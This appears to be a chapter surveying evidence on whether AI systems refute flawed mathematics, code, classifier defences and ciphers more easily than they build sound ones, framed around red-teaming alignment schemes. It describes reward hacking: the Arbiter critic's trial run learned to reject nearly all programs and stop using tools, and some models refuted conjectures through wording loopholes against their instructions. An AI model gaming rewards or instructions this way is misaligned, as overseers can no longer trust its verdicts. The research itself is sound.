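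The construction starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two points are distance 1 apart when they differ by a number of size 1, so a number system with more numbers of size 1 gives more pairs at that distance. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. A counting argument shows that each contains many fractions of size 1 with a common denominator. Each arrangement consists of all the points of one such system within a bounded region, plotted in the plane. Older results in number theory guarantee that there are infinitely many suitable systems.

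OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians had checked the proof. Nine of them (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) published a shorter version, which they had verified themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They wrote that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. The exponent in their worked example exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^-38, so nobody could have noticed the failure by drawing points and counting pairs. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later reports a 14,831-line version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This version assumes two older theorems, which were compared by hand with the original sources. An independent Lean version by another system, Aleph Prover, has about 33,000 lines and relies on the same two theorems.

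Checking this refutation therefore took specialists and then a good deal of machinery. Other refutations are much easier to check. In 2026 an AI system also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial formulas meeting a simple condition on their derivatives can always be reversed by other polynomial formulas. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), that counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among a large number of possibilities. Christiano's point that a correct report of a flaw is easy to confirm fits the Jacobian case very well and the unit distance case only loosely.

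### Gowers on what language models are good at

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, noticed that nearly all the most famous problems solved by language models were solved with examples or counterexamples. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), written a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, he asks why. He doubts that the logical form of the statements is the reason. Vinogradov, for example, proved that there is a number beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally this says that something exists, yet everyone regards it as a theorem, because all the work is in dealing with every number beyond that point.

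Gowers adds that people who prove theorems are also looking for objects most of the time, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work or an intermediate property that links the assumptions to the conclusion. This considerably weakens the simple argument that breaking is easier. A finished proof is itself an object that others can check, so both sides are searching a huge space for one thing that works. But a refuter may find something small, such as a single number, while proofs of interesting conjectures are rarely small.

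His own explanation is that language models know a great deal of mathematics and can afford a large number of failed attempts. He lists eight ways of looking for an example, and thinks about half of them suit these strengths:

- trying stock examples one after another
- building an object step by step so that it meets one requirement after another
- choosing an object at random and showing that it probably works
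- showing that almost every object works

Other methods depend on judging whether an approach is making progress. A mathematician may start with an unspecified object and work out what it must satisfy, try to prove the opposite and study where the proof fails, or repeatedly correct a failed guess. Gowers suspects that people still have an advantage with these methods because they are better at abandoning unpromising lines early. He has no experiment to support this, and he expected the models to keep improving quickly. If he is right, the record of AI counterexamples shows which flaws can be found with broad knowledge and many attempts. It gives less reason to expect AI to find a scheme's only flaw when finding it takes a long series of good judgements.

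### A random sample of conjectures

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often models succeed, so Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of conjectures in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They built a dataset, OpenConjecture, from conjectures in recent mathematics preprints. After they used language models to remove conjectures that seemed to be settled already, 1,924 remained. They drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

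Up to three OpenAI models then tried to prove or refute each conjecture, starting with the weakest model. A conjecture moved on to the next model only if the previous one had left it unresolved. The first model received the whole paper and could search the web. The later ones had no web access and received the conjecture, an extract of the definitions it needed, and the earlier attempts. The median attempt cost less than two dollars in every pass.

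| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| Total | | 200 | 70 | 55 | 75 |

Counterexamples outnumbered proofs in the first two passes but made up only six of the 17 results in the third. An obvious explanation is that conjectures with easy counterexamples dropped out early, as the most common flaws do when a builder repairs a design. But the model also changed, and earlier attempts may help proofs more than counterexamples, since seven of the 11 proofs in the third pass built on work from the first two. The shift could also be chance, because the numbers are small. If each result in the third pass had had the earlier 59% chance of being a counterexample, the probability of six or fewer counterexamples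 would have been about 4%.

The overall lead of 70 counterexamples to 55 proofs is weaker evidence than it looks that refuting is easier than proving. About 60% of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two passes were "off-the-shelf", meaning they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. The rest were standard constructions. In the third pass, five of the six needed a less obvious modification. Jenne and colleagues suggest that some published conjectures are problems that nobody has yet seriously attempted. The early lead may therefore show mainly that fresh conjectures often go untested. That is encouraging for using AI to run routine tests on new alignment schemes, but we can infer little from it about schemes that have already survived those tests. Some of the proofs were easy too, because some conjectures had been settled in later preprints and others followed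 almost immediately from known results.

Many counterexamples also seemed to exploit a mistake in the wording, even though the instructions told the models to read each conjecture as its authors intended. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element. Another offered a graph with a single vertex and labelled it a "literal counterexample". The extracts given to the later models often left out assumptions stated elsewhere in the paper, which may have made the problem worse. Such cases favour the refuter, since one forgotten exception makes a universal statement false but rarely makes it easier to prove. If we count only refutations of what the authors meant, the lead shrinks by an unknown amount and may disappear.

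A new instance of the same model reviewed each result, and 84% passed. A model may fail to see its own kind of mistake, so some of the results that passed are probably wrong too. It is unclear whether these errors inflate the count of proofs or of counterexamples more. Errors may be harder to spot in long proofs than in short counterexamples, in which case the true lead of counterexamples is larger than it appears. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of newly solved problems, and they left expert verification outside the study. Having specialists check 125 results across all of mathematics would have been a large project. Generating the results cost at most a few hundred dollars at median prices, so AI breakers could quickly produce more claimed flaws than people can check.

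The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows how many of the 200 conjectures are false. A model cannot refute a true conjecture or prove a false one, so the fair comparison is between the share of false conjectures it refutes and the share of true ones it proves. Suppose all 125 results are correct. If 80 conjectures are false, the models refuted 88% of the false ones and proved 46% of the true ones. If 120 are false, they refuted 58% and proved 69%. By this measure, refuting is easier only if fewer than 112 of the 200 are false, and the study provides no way to tell.

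### Training a model to refute

How well models refute conjectures may depend partly on what they were trained on. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Disprove* that work on AI and mathematics has concentrated on proofs, leaving few examples that could teach a model to find counterexamples. The only existing collection made to test this skill had 1,216 problems.

Li and colleagues produced more problems by removing assumptions from theorems. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the statement is false, and the counterexample is 2. They generated 575,039 candidate problems this way from about 322,000 theorems, many of them steps taken from AI-written proofs. Not every candidate is false, because a theorem may remain true without an assumption that its proof happened to use. A problem counts as solved only when Lean accepts a proof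 that a counterexample exists.

The method also gives the model partial credit. Any counterexample to the shortened statement must violate the missing assumption, since otherwise it would contradict the original theorem. In the example, the counterexample must be a number no greater than 2. The model gets a small reward for proving that its candidate violates the assumption, even if it cannot prove the rest. On held-out problems, training with partial credit raised the single-attempt success rate from 43% to about 49%.

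Li and colleagues compared their system, built from two small open models, with other provers and general-purpose models on three further sets of problems. With one attempt per problem, it solved 222 of 1,058 problems based on textbooks of counterexamples, while the best competitor solved 127. The other two sets each contained faulty statements, 3,000 per set. The system solved 174 of those taken from errors in translating theorems into Lean, compared with 111 for the best competitor, and 213 of those taken from errors in proof steps, compared with 144. Most problems in all three sets remained unsolved, though some were defective.

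The experiment shows that refuting improves with training, though it doesn't compare refuting with proving. Systems built to prove theorems were much worse at refuting than a system of similar size that had practised it. So a developer who wants an AI breaker shouldn't assume that a model that writes good proposals will be equally good at attacking them. Developers might be able to use the same method on alignment schemes, by removing one assumption from an argument that a scheme is sound and asking for a case where the scheme then fails. But for most alignment schemes, no program like Lean can check the answer.

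### Wording and idea

Many of the conjectures refuted in OpenConjecture are easy to repair, for example by adding "with at least two vertices". A repair is less certain for the Mertens conjecture. Its disproof in 1985 did not rule out the weaker claim that M(x) stays within *some* fixed multiple of √x, although most experts think that is false too. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) recounts that Thomas Stieltjes had claimed in 1885 to have a proof of this weaker claim. Hurst's calculations rule out every multiple up to 1.83, so replacing √x with 1.5√x would not save Mertens, but they leave open whether some larger multiple works. The unit distance disproof goes further and rules out every version of the claim that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, so no small change of wording can repair it.

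Flaws in alignment schemes differ in the same way. Suppose a builder proposes to reward a model for every answer that human raters judge true. A breaker might point out that the model can collect the reward by answering every question with "2 + 2 = 4". The builder can fix this by requiring answers to be relevant, leaving the rest of the scheme unchanged. But if the breaker shows that raters can be persuaded of a relevant falsehood, every version that relies on those raters' unaided judgement has the same problem. Both are counterexamples to the scheme as written, but only the second gives the builder a reason to abandon the approach.

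Counting the flaws an AI breaker finds can therefore be misleading, especially if the breaker earns credit for each one, because flaws in wording are usually easier to find than flaws in the underlying idea. In the OpenConjecture study, the models often listed the changes that would rule out their own counterexamples. A builder could ask the breaker for such a change with every reported flaw, make it, and send the revised scheme back for another attack. A flaw that keeps reappearing after sensible repairs is probably in the scheme's underlying idea.

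But flaws of wording matter more in alignment than in mathematics. Mathematicians who read a carelessly worded conjecture can work out what its author meant. Training rewards whatever satisfies the rule as written, so a loophole that one extra sentence would close can shape a model's behaviour if it is still there when training begins.

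## Faulty programs: solving a problem against breaking a wrong solution

Programming contests allow a more direct test than mathematics, because researchers can compare how often a model solves a problem with how often it breaks a wrong solution to the same problem. Writing a correct program corresponds to designing a sound scheme, and an input that makes a wrong program fail is a counterexample. A comparison in early 2025 suggested that breaking wrong solutions was much harder than solving the problems.

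### The REFUTE benchmark

Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests. Each problem describes a task and the inputs that a program must handle. The site runs every submitted program on hidden tests, and other contestants can "hack" a program by supplying a valid input that makes it fail.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a test for language models based on hacking. It consists of 324 problems from contests held between January 2024 and January 2025, each paired with one wrong program. The model reads the problem and the wrong program, then writes code to print an input that makes the program fail. A script checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, and the model succeeds if the wrong program and a correct one produce different outputs on it.

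The paper illustrates this with the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items worth as much as possible without exceeding a weight limit. A tempting but wrong program repeatedly takes whichever item that still fits has the most value per kilogram. Suppose the limit is 9 kg and the items are one $8 item weighing 7 kg and three $3 items weighing 3 kg each. The $8 item is worth about $1.14 per kilogram and the others $1, so the program takes the $8 item first. Nothing else fits in the remaining 2 kg, so the program outputs $8. But the three smaller items together weigh exactly 9 kg and are worth $9.

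Anyone can check this counterexample in a few seconds. To find it, the breaker has to notice that the program ignores wasted space and then choose numbers for which the waste matters. With the same items and a limit of 8 kg or 10 kg, the program gets the right answer.

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, broke between 7% and 9% of the programs, depending on its instructions and on whether it could run code. DeepSeek-R1 broke between 5% and 9%, and the other three models in the paper stayed below 5%. Judging by their contest ratings, however, o3-mini could solve 48.7% of the same problems and R1 could solve 44%.

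Sinha and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they did not know what the right program looked like. Showing them the correct program as well raised o3-mini's success rate only from 8.9% to 9.3%, and R1 did slightly worse than before. The researchers concluded that refuting a subtly wrong solution can be harder for a model than solving the problem.

### What the comparison leaves out

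The 49% and 9% figures differ in more than the task. For each problem, Sinha and colleagues chose one wrong submission, strictly preferring those that had passed all the problem setters' tests before someone found an input that broke them. After that, they favoured programs that had passed more tests and programs by highly rated contestants. REFUTE therefore compares solving a typical problem with breaking one of the hardest-to-detect wrong answers to it.

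They also removed 58 programs that random inputs could break within a minute, and 21 in which a contestant had planted an obvious trap as bait for hackers. The random-input filter explains only part of the gap. If those 58 programs were put back and o3-mini broke all of them, its success rate would rise to about 23%, still less than half of its estimated solving rate. The preference for well-disguised programs probably explains more of the gap.

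It also means that the builder and the breaker faced different standards. A program counts as a solution on Codeforces if it passes the official tests, and the wrong programs that REFUTE preferred had passed them. A model that wrote one of these programs would have received credit for solving the problem until somebody hacked it. REFUTE deliberately collects such cases, but they are rare and make little difference to overall solving rates. When *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) rescored five models against harder tests, their solving rates fell by only 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points.

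The solving rates are also estimates, which Sinha and colleagues calculated from the Codeforces ratings that developers had reported for their models. Codeforces rates problems and people on the same scale, so that a contestant should solve about half of the problems that match their own rating. Sinha and colleagues did not test o3-mini on solving the 324 problems, and it might have solved considerably more or fewer than 49%.

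A further result complicates the finding that a correct program barely helps. In a test reported on a conference poster, Sinha, Goel and colleagues told models to generate many inputs and compare the wrong program's outputs with the correct program's. DeepSeek-V3 broke 15.1% of the wrong programs, compared with 3.7% when it had the correct program but no such instruction. Its contest rating implied that it could solve only 10.8% of the problems. A correct program therefore helps a model much more as a checker in a search than as something to read. But a breaker can use this method only if someone has already done the builder's job of writing a correct program.

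REFUTE shows only that, in early 2025, models that could probably solve many contest problems could seldom break a subtly wrong solution to one, even when given a correct solution. It doesn't establish that ordinary wrong programs are harder to break than correct programs are to write.

Ordinary bugs can be much easier to expose. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment on short Python programs, each broken by a single deliberate change, such as to a comparison or the end of a range. Before any special training, a model with 3 billion parameters produced valid counterexamples 61% of the time. That model is far weaker than o3-mini, so the difficulty depends heavily on the kind of flaw.

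### Results from 2026

Models now do much better even on well-hidden bugs. Shi and colleagues built CodeHacker, a system that lets a model run the program it is attacking, do calculations and revise failed attacks. They tested it on wrong programs that had passed a dataset's own tests. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of them, GPT-5-Mini 51% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 36%.

The same three models solved 83%, 78% and 79% of problems in a programming test. They therefore solved problems more often than they broke wrong solutions, though the two tests may not have used the same problems. When Shi and colleagues switched off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning, its solving rate fell from 83% to 62%, but its rate of breaking wrong solutions fell from 65% to 24%. Finding these flaws seems to depend more on long reasoning than writing a solution does.

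Known attacks can make the search for an input that breaks a program almost automatic. Some programs compare long strings by *hashing* them, or reducing each string to a short number. Two different strings can have the same number, and such a program then treats them as equal. CodeHacker includes standard methods for constructing such pairs. These methods applied to only about 0.4% of submissions but broke all of those.

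*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on two further collections. One has 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests of a contest site, the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), before another user found an input that broke them. These programs closely resemble the ones REFUTE preferred. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of them in a single attempt without running any code, and the best model in the comparison broke 77%. The models did even better on the other collection, which comes from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) and has wrong programs ranging from near misses to ones that fail most tests.

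| Study | Wrong programs | Model | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, February 2025 | Subtle Codeforces failures | o3-mini (high) | 9% |
| Shi and colleagues, February 2026 | Missed by a dataset's tests | DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | UOJ, hacked after passing the tests | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | USACO, harder divisions | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% |

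The rows use different programs and give the models different tools, so the rise from 9% to 67% does not measure progress on one test. REFUTE also excluded programs that random inputs could break, which may have left it with flaws that are harder to expose. Still, REFUTE's result is too outdated to cite as evidence that today's models cannot break subtly wrong code.

It is less clear whether models now break wrong solutions at a higher rate than they solve problems. A fair comparison needs both success rates for the same model on the same problems, using wrong programs that were not chosen because their bugs are hard to find.

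### Sensing an error and pointing to it

REFUTE gives the model only wrong programs, whereas a breaker who examines a new alignment scheme must first judge whether it has a flaw at all. *VIBEPASS* (2026), another test built on faulty code, has one setting in which the model knows that the program has a bug and another in which it must decide whether there is one. The model must also state the correct output for its failing input, so it can fail either by missing the bug or by stating the wrong output.

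Being able to tell that something is wrong doesn't guarantee being able to say what. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied this difference at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the source of Leike's figure that critiques helped people find 50% more flaws. They trained models to write summaries and to criticise them, and compared three abilities:

- *generation*, how good the model's own answers are
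- *discrimination*, how well the model can tell good answers from flawed ones, without giving a reason
- *critique*, how well the model can describe a flaw so that a person recognises it

A model that is better at recognising good answers than at writing them can improve its output by writing several answers and picking the best. If it is also better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining what is wrong with them, its critiques leave out information it has about the flaws. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But the models remained better at recognising flaws in their own answers than at explaining them, and the gap did not appear to shrink as the models grew. This is a problem for Leike's plan, because a person cannot check a report that says only that an answer is flawed.

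Two years later OpenAI trained a critic for computer code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. The developers used these examples, along with human ratings, to train the critic. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's comments to human reviewers' comments in 63% of cases. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

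But the critic also invented bugs. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The comments were in prose, so somebody still had to decide whether each reported bug was real.

Deng and colleagues trained a newer critic, Arbiter, whose reports a computer can check. It receives a contest problem and a program that may be faulty, and can write and run its own tests. It then gives a verdict, a description of any suspected fault, and code that generates a failing input. It has no access to a correct solution or the official tests.

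In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could score well by rejecting nearly everything. It went from using its tools about five times per program to less than once, and its accuracy on a separate set of programs never exceeded 58%. In the real training, correctly calling a program wrong earned only 0.05 out of 1, and finding an input that broke the program earned another 0.75. The share of wrong programs that the model could break rose from 41% to 63%, and the accuracy of its verdicts on the USACO programs rose from 71% to 87%.

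The trial run also suggests caution about any apparent gap between discrimination and critique. Without tools, the untrained model called 88% of the hacked UOJ programs wrong but could break only 11% of them. The 88% probably reflects mostly indiscriminate rejection, rather than knowledge of flaws that the model could not point to. Every program in that collection is wrong, so a model that always answered "wrong" would score 100%. On the harder USACO problems, where a third of the programs are correct, the same model's verdicts were 65% accurate, slightly worse than if it had rejected every program.

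After training, Arbiter's verdicts on the harder USACO problems were about 85% accurate, and it broke 79% of the wrong programs. For code of this kind, training on evidence that a computer can check seems to make a model nearly as good at pointing to an error as at sensing that there is one. Saunders and colleagues studied summaries, where a computer could not check the evidence and so could not provide the reward.

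Approving a program remains a matter of judgement. No single input can show that a program is right, so Arbiter earned the full reward for correctly accepting a program without offering any evidence. In one run, 78% of the programs it accepted on the harder USACO problems were correct, compared with a third of the programs in the whole collection. Punishing false approvals more heavily raised this to 81%, but reduced the share of correct programs that the model approved from 77% to 63%. Christiano left open how much to trust an AI's report that no problems remain. Here an approval was informative, but about one in five approved programs still had a flaw.

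### What makes a flaw findable

Breakers can also find flaws that official tests have missed. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined 20,375 programs that AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, had accepted. They gave five coding agents each problem and one accepted solution, but not the programs under attack, and asked them to write tests. An agent based on GPT-5.4 exposed 589 faulty programs, the most successful agent exposed 597, and all five together exposed 906, so each agent missed at least a third of the faulty programs that the group found. AtCoder's own tests were still slightly better at catching the programs that the site had rejected.

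The harder part was establishing which failures were real. Xie and colleagues treated the output that eight accepted solutions agreed on as the right one for each test. By this standard, the GPT-5.4 agent's tests produced 729 reproducible failures. In 125 of these cases, nearly all on a single problem, a wider vote among accepted programs disagreed with the eight solutions. Another 15 failures were only differences in rounding. About 19% of the apparent flaws therefore came from the checking method rather than the programs.

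Illegal inputs caused more trouble. A problem's rules may guarantee, for example, that a network contains no loops, so a program that fails on a network with a loop can still be correct. Across the five agents, Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 programs that had been flagged as faulty, because every input that broke them violated the problem's rules. After all these filters, people reviewed a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

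These checks were possible because a contest problem defines exactly which inputs are legal and which outputs are right. Even with these definitions, a checker can be hard to build. REFUTE left out 152 of its original 647 problems because they required more complicated grading. Shi and colleagues needed human experts to write or repair the checking programs in fewer than 5% of cases. Some problems, for instance, only allow networks that have a route through every point exactly once, and deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete.

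Even when someone correctly suspects a bug, it can be difficult to find an input that triggers it. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WitnessGym*, planted bugs in six real Java projects to create 1,300 cases. They told coding agents the type and location of each bug and asked them to write a test that exposed it. An existing test could already expose each bug, but the agents did not see that test. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases on average.

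Agents succeeded less often when the bug sat in a longer chain of function calls, because they had to work out the conditions under which the faulty line would matter. When the best agent failed, it had the right suspicion and location and a working copy of the software, but it still could not demonstrate the flaw. This is a mild form of the objection that a failure may be as hard to demonstrate as to prevent.

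Contest code favours the breaker about as much as any subject can. Programs run in seconds, so a breaker can test thousands of guesses. The problem statement defines failure, and comparison with a correct solution can usually settle disputes. Alignment schemes are much harder to test quickly, their failures are much less clearly defined, and there is no correct scheme to compare them with.

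## Image-classifier defences and ciphers: the record of published breaks

Defences for image classifiers resemble alignment schemes more than contest programs do, because the builders of these defences try to guarantee how a trained neural network will behave when someone is working to make it fail. Researchers have been proposing and breaking them for about a decade.

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier mislabels it. In a common test, each colour value of each pixel may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary classifier that labels 95% of unaltered test pictures correctly can fall to 0% on pictures altered within that limit.

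A defence is a way of building or training a classifier so that these changes no longer cause wrong answers. Its builders might claim that for 80% of the test pictures, no permitted change produces a wrong answer. The claim allows failures on the other 20%, but for each picture it covers, it applies to every permitted change, which makes it as universal as the claim that an alignment scheme is sound. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has up to about 10^3,780 permitted versions.

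To refute the claim, a breaker supplies altered versions of the test pictures that bring the accuracy well below 80%. Anyone can check them by measuring the changes and running the classifier. The correct label for a picture is rarely in dispute, because the changes are too small to alter what it shows.

### Nine defences, then thirteen

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine were presented, without proof, as able to withstand a breaker with full access. The breakers knew each network's design and weights and how the defence worked, but not the random choices that some defences made while running. They kept their attacks within the limits set in each defence's paper, and got around six of the defences completely and a seventh partly.

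The standard attacks calculate which small changes push the classifier towards a wrong answer, and all seven defences made that calculation fail or give useless results. When the attacks failed, the builders concluded that their classifiers were robust. Athalye and colleagues repaired the search and found pictures that the classifiers still got wrong. One team had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible", but that attack reduced its classifier's accuracy to zero, from 32.8% under the team's own best attack. The earlier arithmetic about failed searches assumed a fixed catch rate, but a defence can lower that rate without removing any flaws.

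In the partial break, the attackers could construct images that would fool a perfect version of the defence, but imperfections in the real version often stopped those images from working. A second attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

Builders responded by testing their defences with *adaptive attacks*, which a breaker designs for one particular defence. Almost no defence papers included such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated every one. Most of the thirteen added no protection. The breakers again had full access, including the source code. Before publishing, they offered each team their code or the altered pictures to verify the result. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks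 worked, and the other did not reply.

The successful attacks used only known tools and were simpler than the ones the builders had tried. Tramèr and colleagues found that builders often reused an attack that had beaten someone else's defence, without adapting it to their own. Bruce Schneier has long said that anyone can design a cipher that they cannot break themselves. Likewise, when builders fail to break their own classifier defence, the reason may be only that they attacked it poorly.

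*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak defences were not significantly harder to break than the individual defences.

These two studies are the clearest evidence so far that breaking can be easier than building. A handful of people, using known methods, refuted claims that many separate teams had worked to establish. But every break began with a finished classifier that the breakers could inspect and run as often as they liked. They didn't have to predict from a description how a network would behave once trained. Even with a finished classifier, a breaker with less access might do worse. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines this question for some of the same kinds of defence.

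### What held up

The main defence to survive was *adversarial training*, in which the builder attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered pictures. In the 2018 study, a network trained this way kept 47% accuracy under attack at the usual limit of 8 steps, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what its builders had claimed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, wrote that among defences without a proof, only adversarial training had stood the test of time.

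It survived partly because its builders claimed less. An accuracy of 47% still means an attacker can fool the classifier on more than half of the pictures. Training against one kind of change also gives only limited protection against others. Robustness can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, and Tramèr cites a proof that this trade-off is unavoidable for certain tasks.

Attempts to improve on adversarial training sometimes made it worse. One 2018 defence added a new way of encoding pixels and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Its true accuracy was at most 30%, lower than for adversarial training alone, because its builders had trained the network against a weak attack.

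Some defences come with a mathematical proof that, for certain pictures, no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer. These guarantees hold however clever the breaker is, but they cover fewer pictures than unproven defences appear to protect. In 2021, with a limit of 4 steps, the best proof that Tramèr cites covered 39% of test pictures, while the best classifier without a proof kept about 79% accuracy under the strongest attacks available. A builder who insisted on a proof therefore gave up about half of the apparent robustness, though nobody knows how much of that half would survive stronger attacks.

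### Detection as a shortcut

Classifying altered pictures correctly is so hard that many builders instead tried to have the classifier recognise them and refuse to answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reported ways around ten such detectors. Tramèr later proved that detecting altered pictures is easier than classifying them by much less than it seems, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the original picture was.

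Suppose a detector is reliable for changes of up to 8 steps to a photograph of a cat, meaning that it labels the original "cat" and, for each changed version, either answers "cat" or refuses to answer. We can use it to build a classifier that always answers and is reliable for changes of up to 4 steps. If an attacker submits a version within 4 steps of the original, the detector either labels it "cat" or refuses. If it refuses, the classifier searches all pictures within 4 steps of the submitted picture for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. The search always succeeds because the original is among those pictures. Any picture it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, so the detector must label it "cat".

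A good detector therefore yields an equally good classifier for changes half as large. Conversely, a classifier that is reliable up to 4 steps yields a detector that is reliable up to 8, if the detector rejects any picture that has a differently labelled picture nearby, much as Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack does.

The theorem leaves open that a practical detector might exist without a practical classifier, because the search it relies on is far too slow to run on a real network. Tramèr answers that robust classifiers seem to be held back by a shortage of data rather than computing time, and that even a very slow classifier of this quality would be a breakthrough. He presents this as a judgement about current methods, and a new method could overturn it.

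He then used the theorem to check published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any known. The results for one of these detectors implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of a size at which the best known classifier reached 30%. Another was reported to withstand changes larger than the average gap between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would often let an attacker replace the image with one of a different digit.

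This gives a breaker a useful option that the four tasks leave out. A reviewer can say, without producing an altered picture, that a claim is probably false because it implies something nobody knows how to achieve. Later attacks broke many of these detectors. The argument depends on a measure of distance between pictures. Tramèr notes that it fails even for stickers placed on part of an image, because the usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't add up in the way the proof needs. The theorem cannot settle whether an alignment scheme makes its task easier by replacing "always answer well" with "flag bad answers".

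### AI agents as breakers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences. Two of those researchers later helped to test whether AI agents could carry out such attacks unaided. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with published code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours of effort, often because it needed outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The researchers added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published ideas as short, clear exercises.

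An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions of the pictures that stay within a set limit on changes. A script measures the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures, and the defence counts as broken if accuracy falls below half its normal level. This check needs no human judgement, and the agent can use any method of attack.

| Breaker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
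|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the version that Carlini and colleagues published at the ICML conference later in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, which use tidy code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

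Much of the difficulty with real defences was in getting the software to work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 defences, and in 20 of these cases it never got the defence running in the standard form that the rest of the attack required. In the first round of tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacked. Carlini and colleagues also gave the agent an already published attack that showed what was wrong with the defence, but this did not significantly improve its success rate.

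An agent's failure on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that a defence is sound. The scores also don't show whether an AI finds breaking defences easier than building them, since nobody asked the agents to design a defence that would survive. Attempts were cheap even in early 2025, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a developer could afford to run many.

The scores are also old for this field, and today's coding agents would probably handle awkward research code much better. According to *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help have since devised attack algorithms for language models that outperform more than 30 existing ones. Tramèr and colleagues were right that builders can't rely on one standard attack, but their claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong.

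### The break of SIKE

Attacks on image classifiers are often quick both to devise and to run. In cryptography, the time it takes to devise an attack can differ greatly from the time it takes to run it. SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over a line others can listen to. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which threaten the methods in common use. SIKE produces the key and leaves the encryption to something else, so it isn't strictly a cipher. But its designers made the same kind of claim that a cipher's designers make, that nobody who sees the public messages can work out the secret in a feasible time.

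SIKE is based on SIDH, a design from 2011. Earlier attacks on SIDH were far too slow to be practical or worked only in special circumstances, such as unusual settings or a reused key, according to *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023). On 5 July 2022 NIST, the US standards institute, advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant methods. Less than four weeks later, Castryck and Decru published a program that recovered the key of SIKEp434, the weakest version in the competition, in about an hour on a single processor core.

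Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that the attack broke the three larger, stronger versions of SIKE in about 2, 8 and 20 hours. It broke a smaller challenge version, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in less than five minutes.

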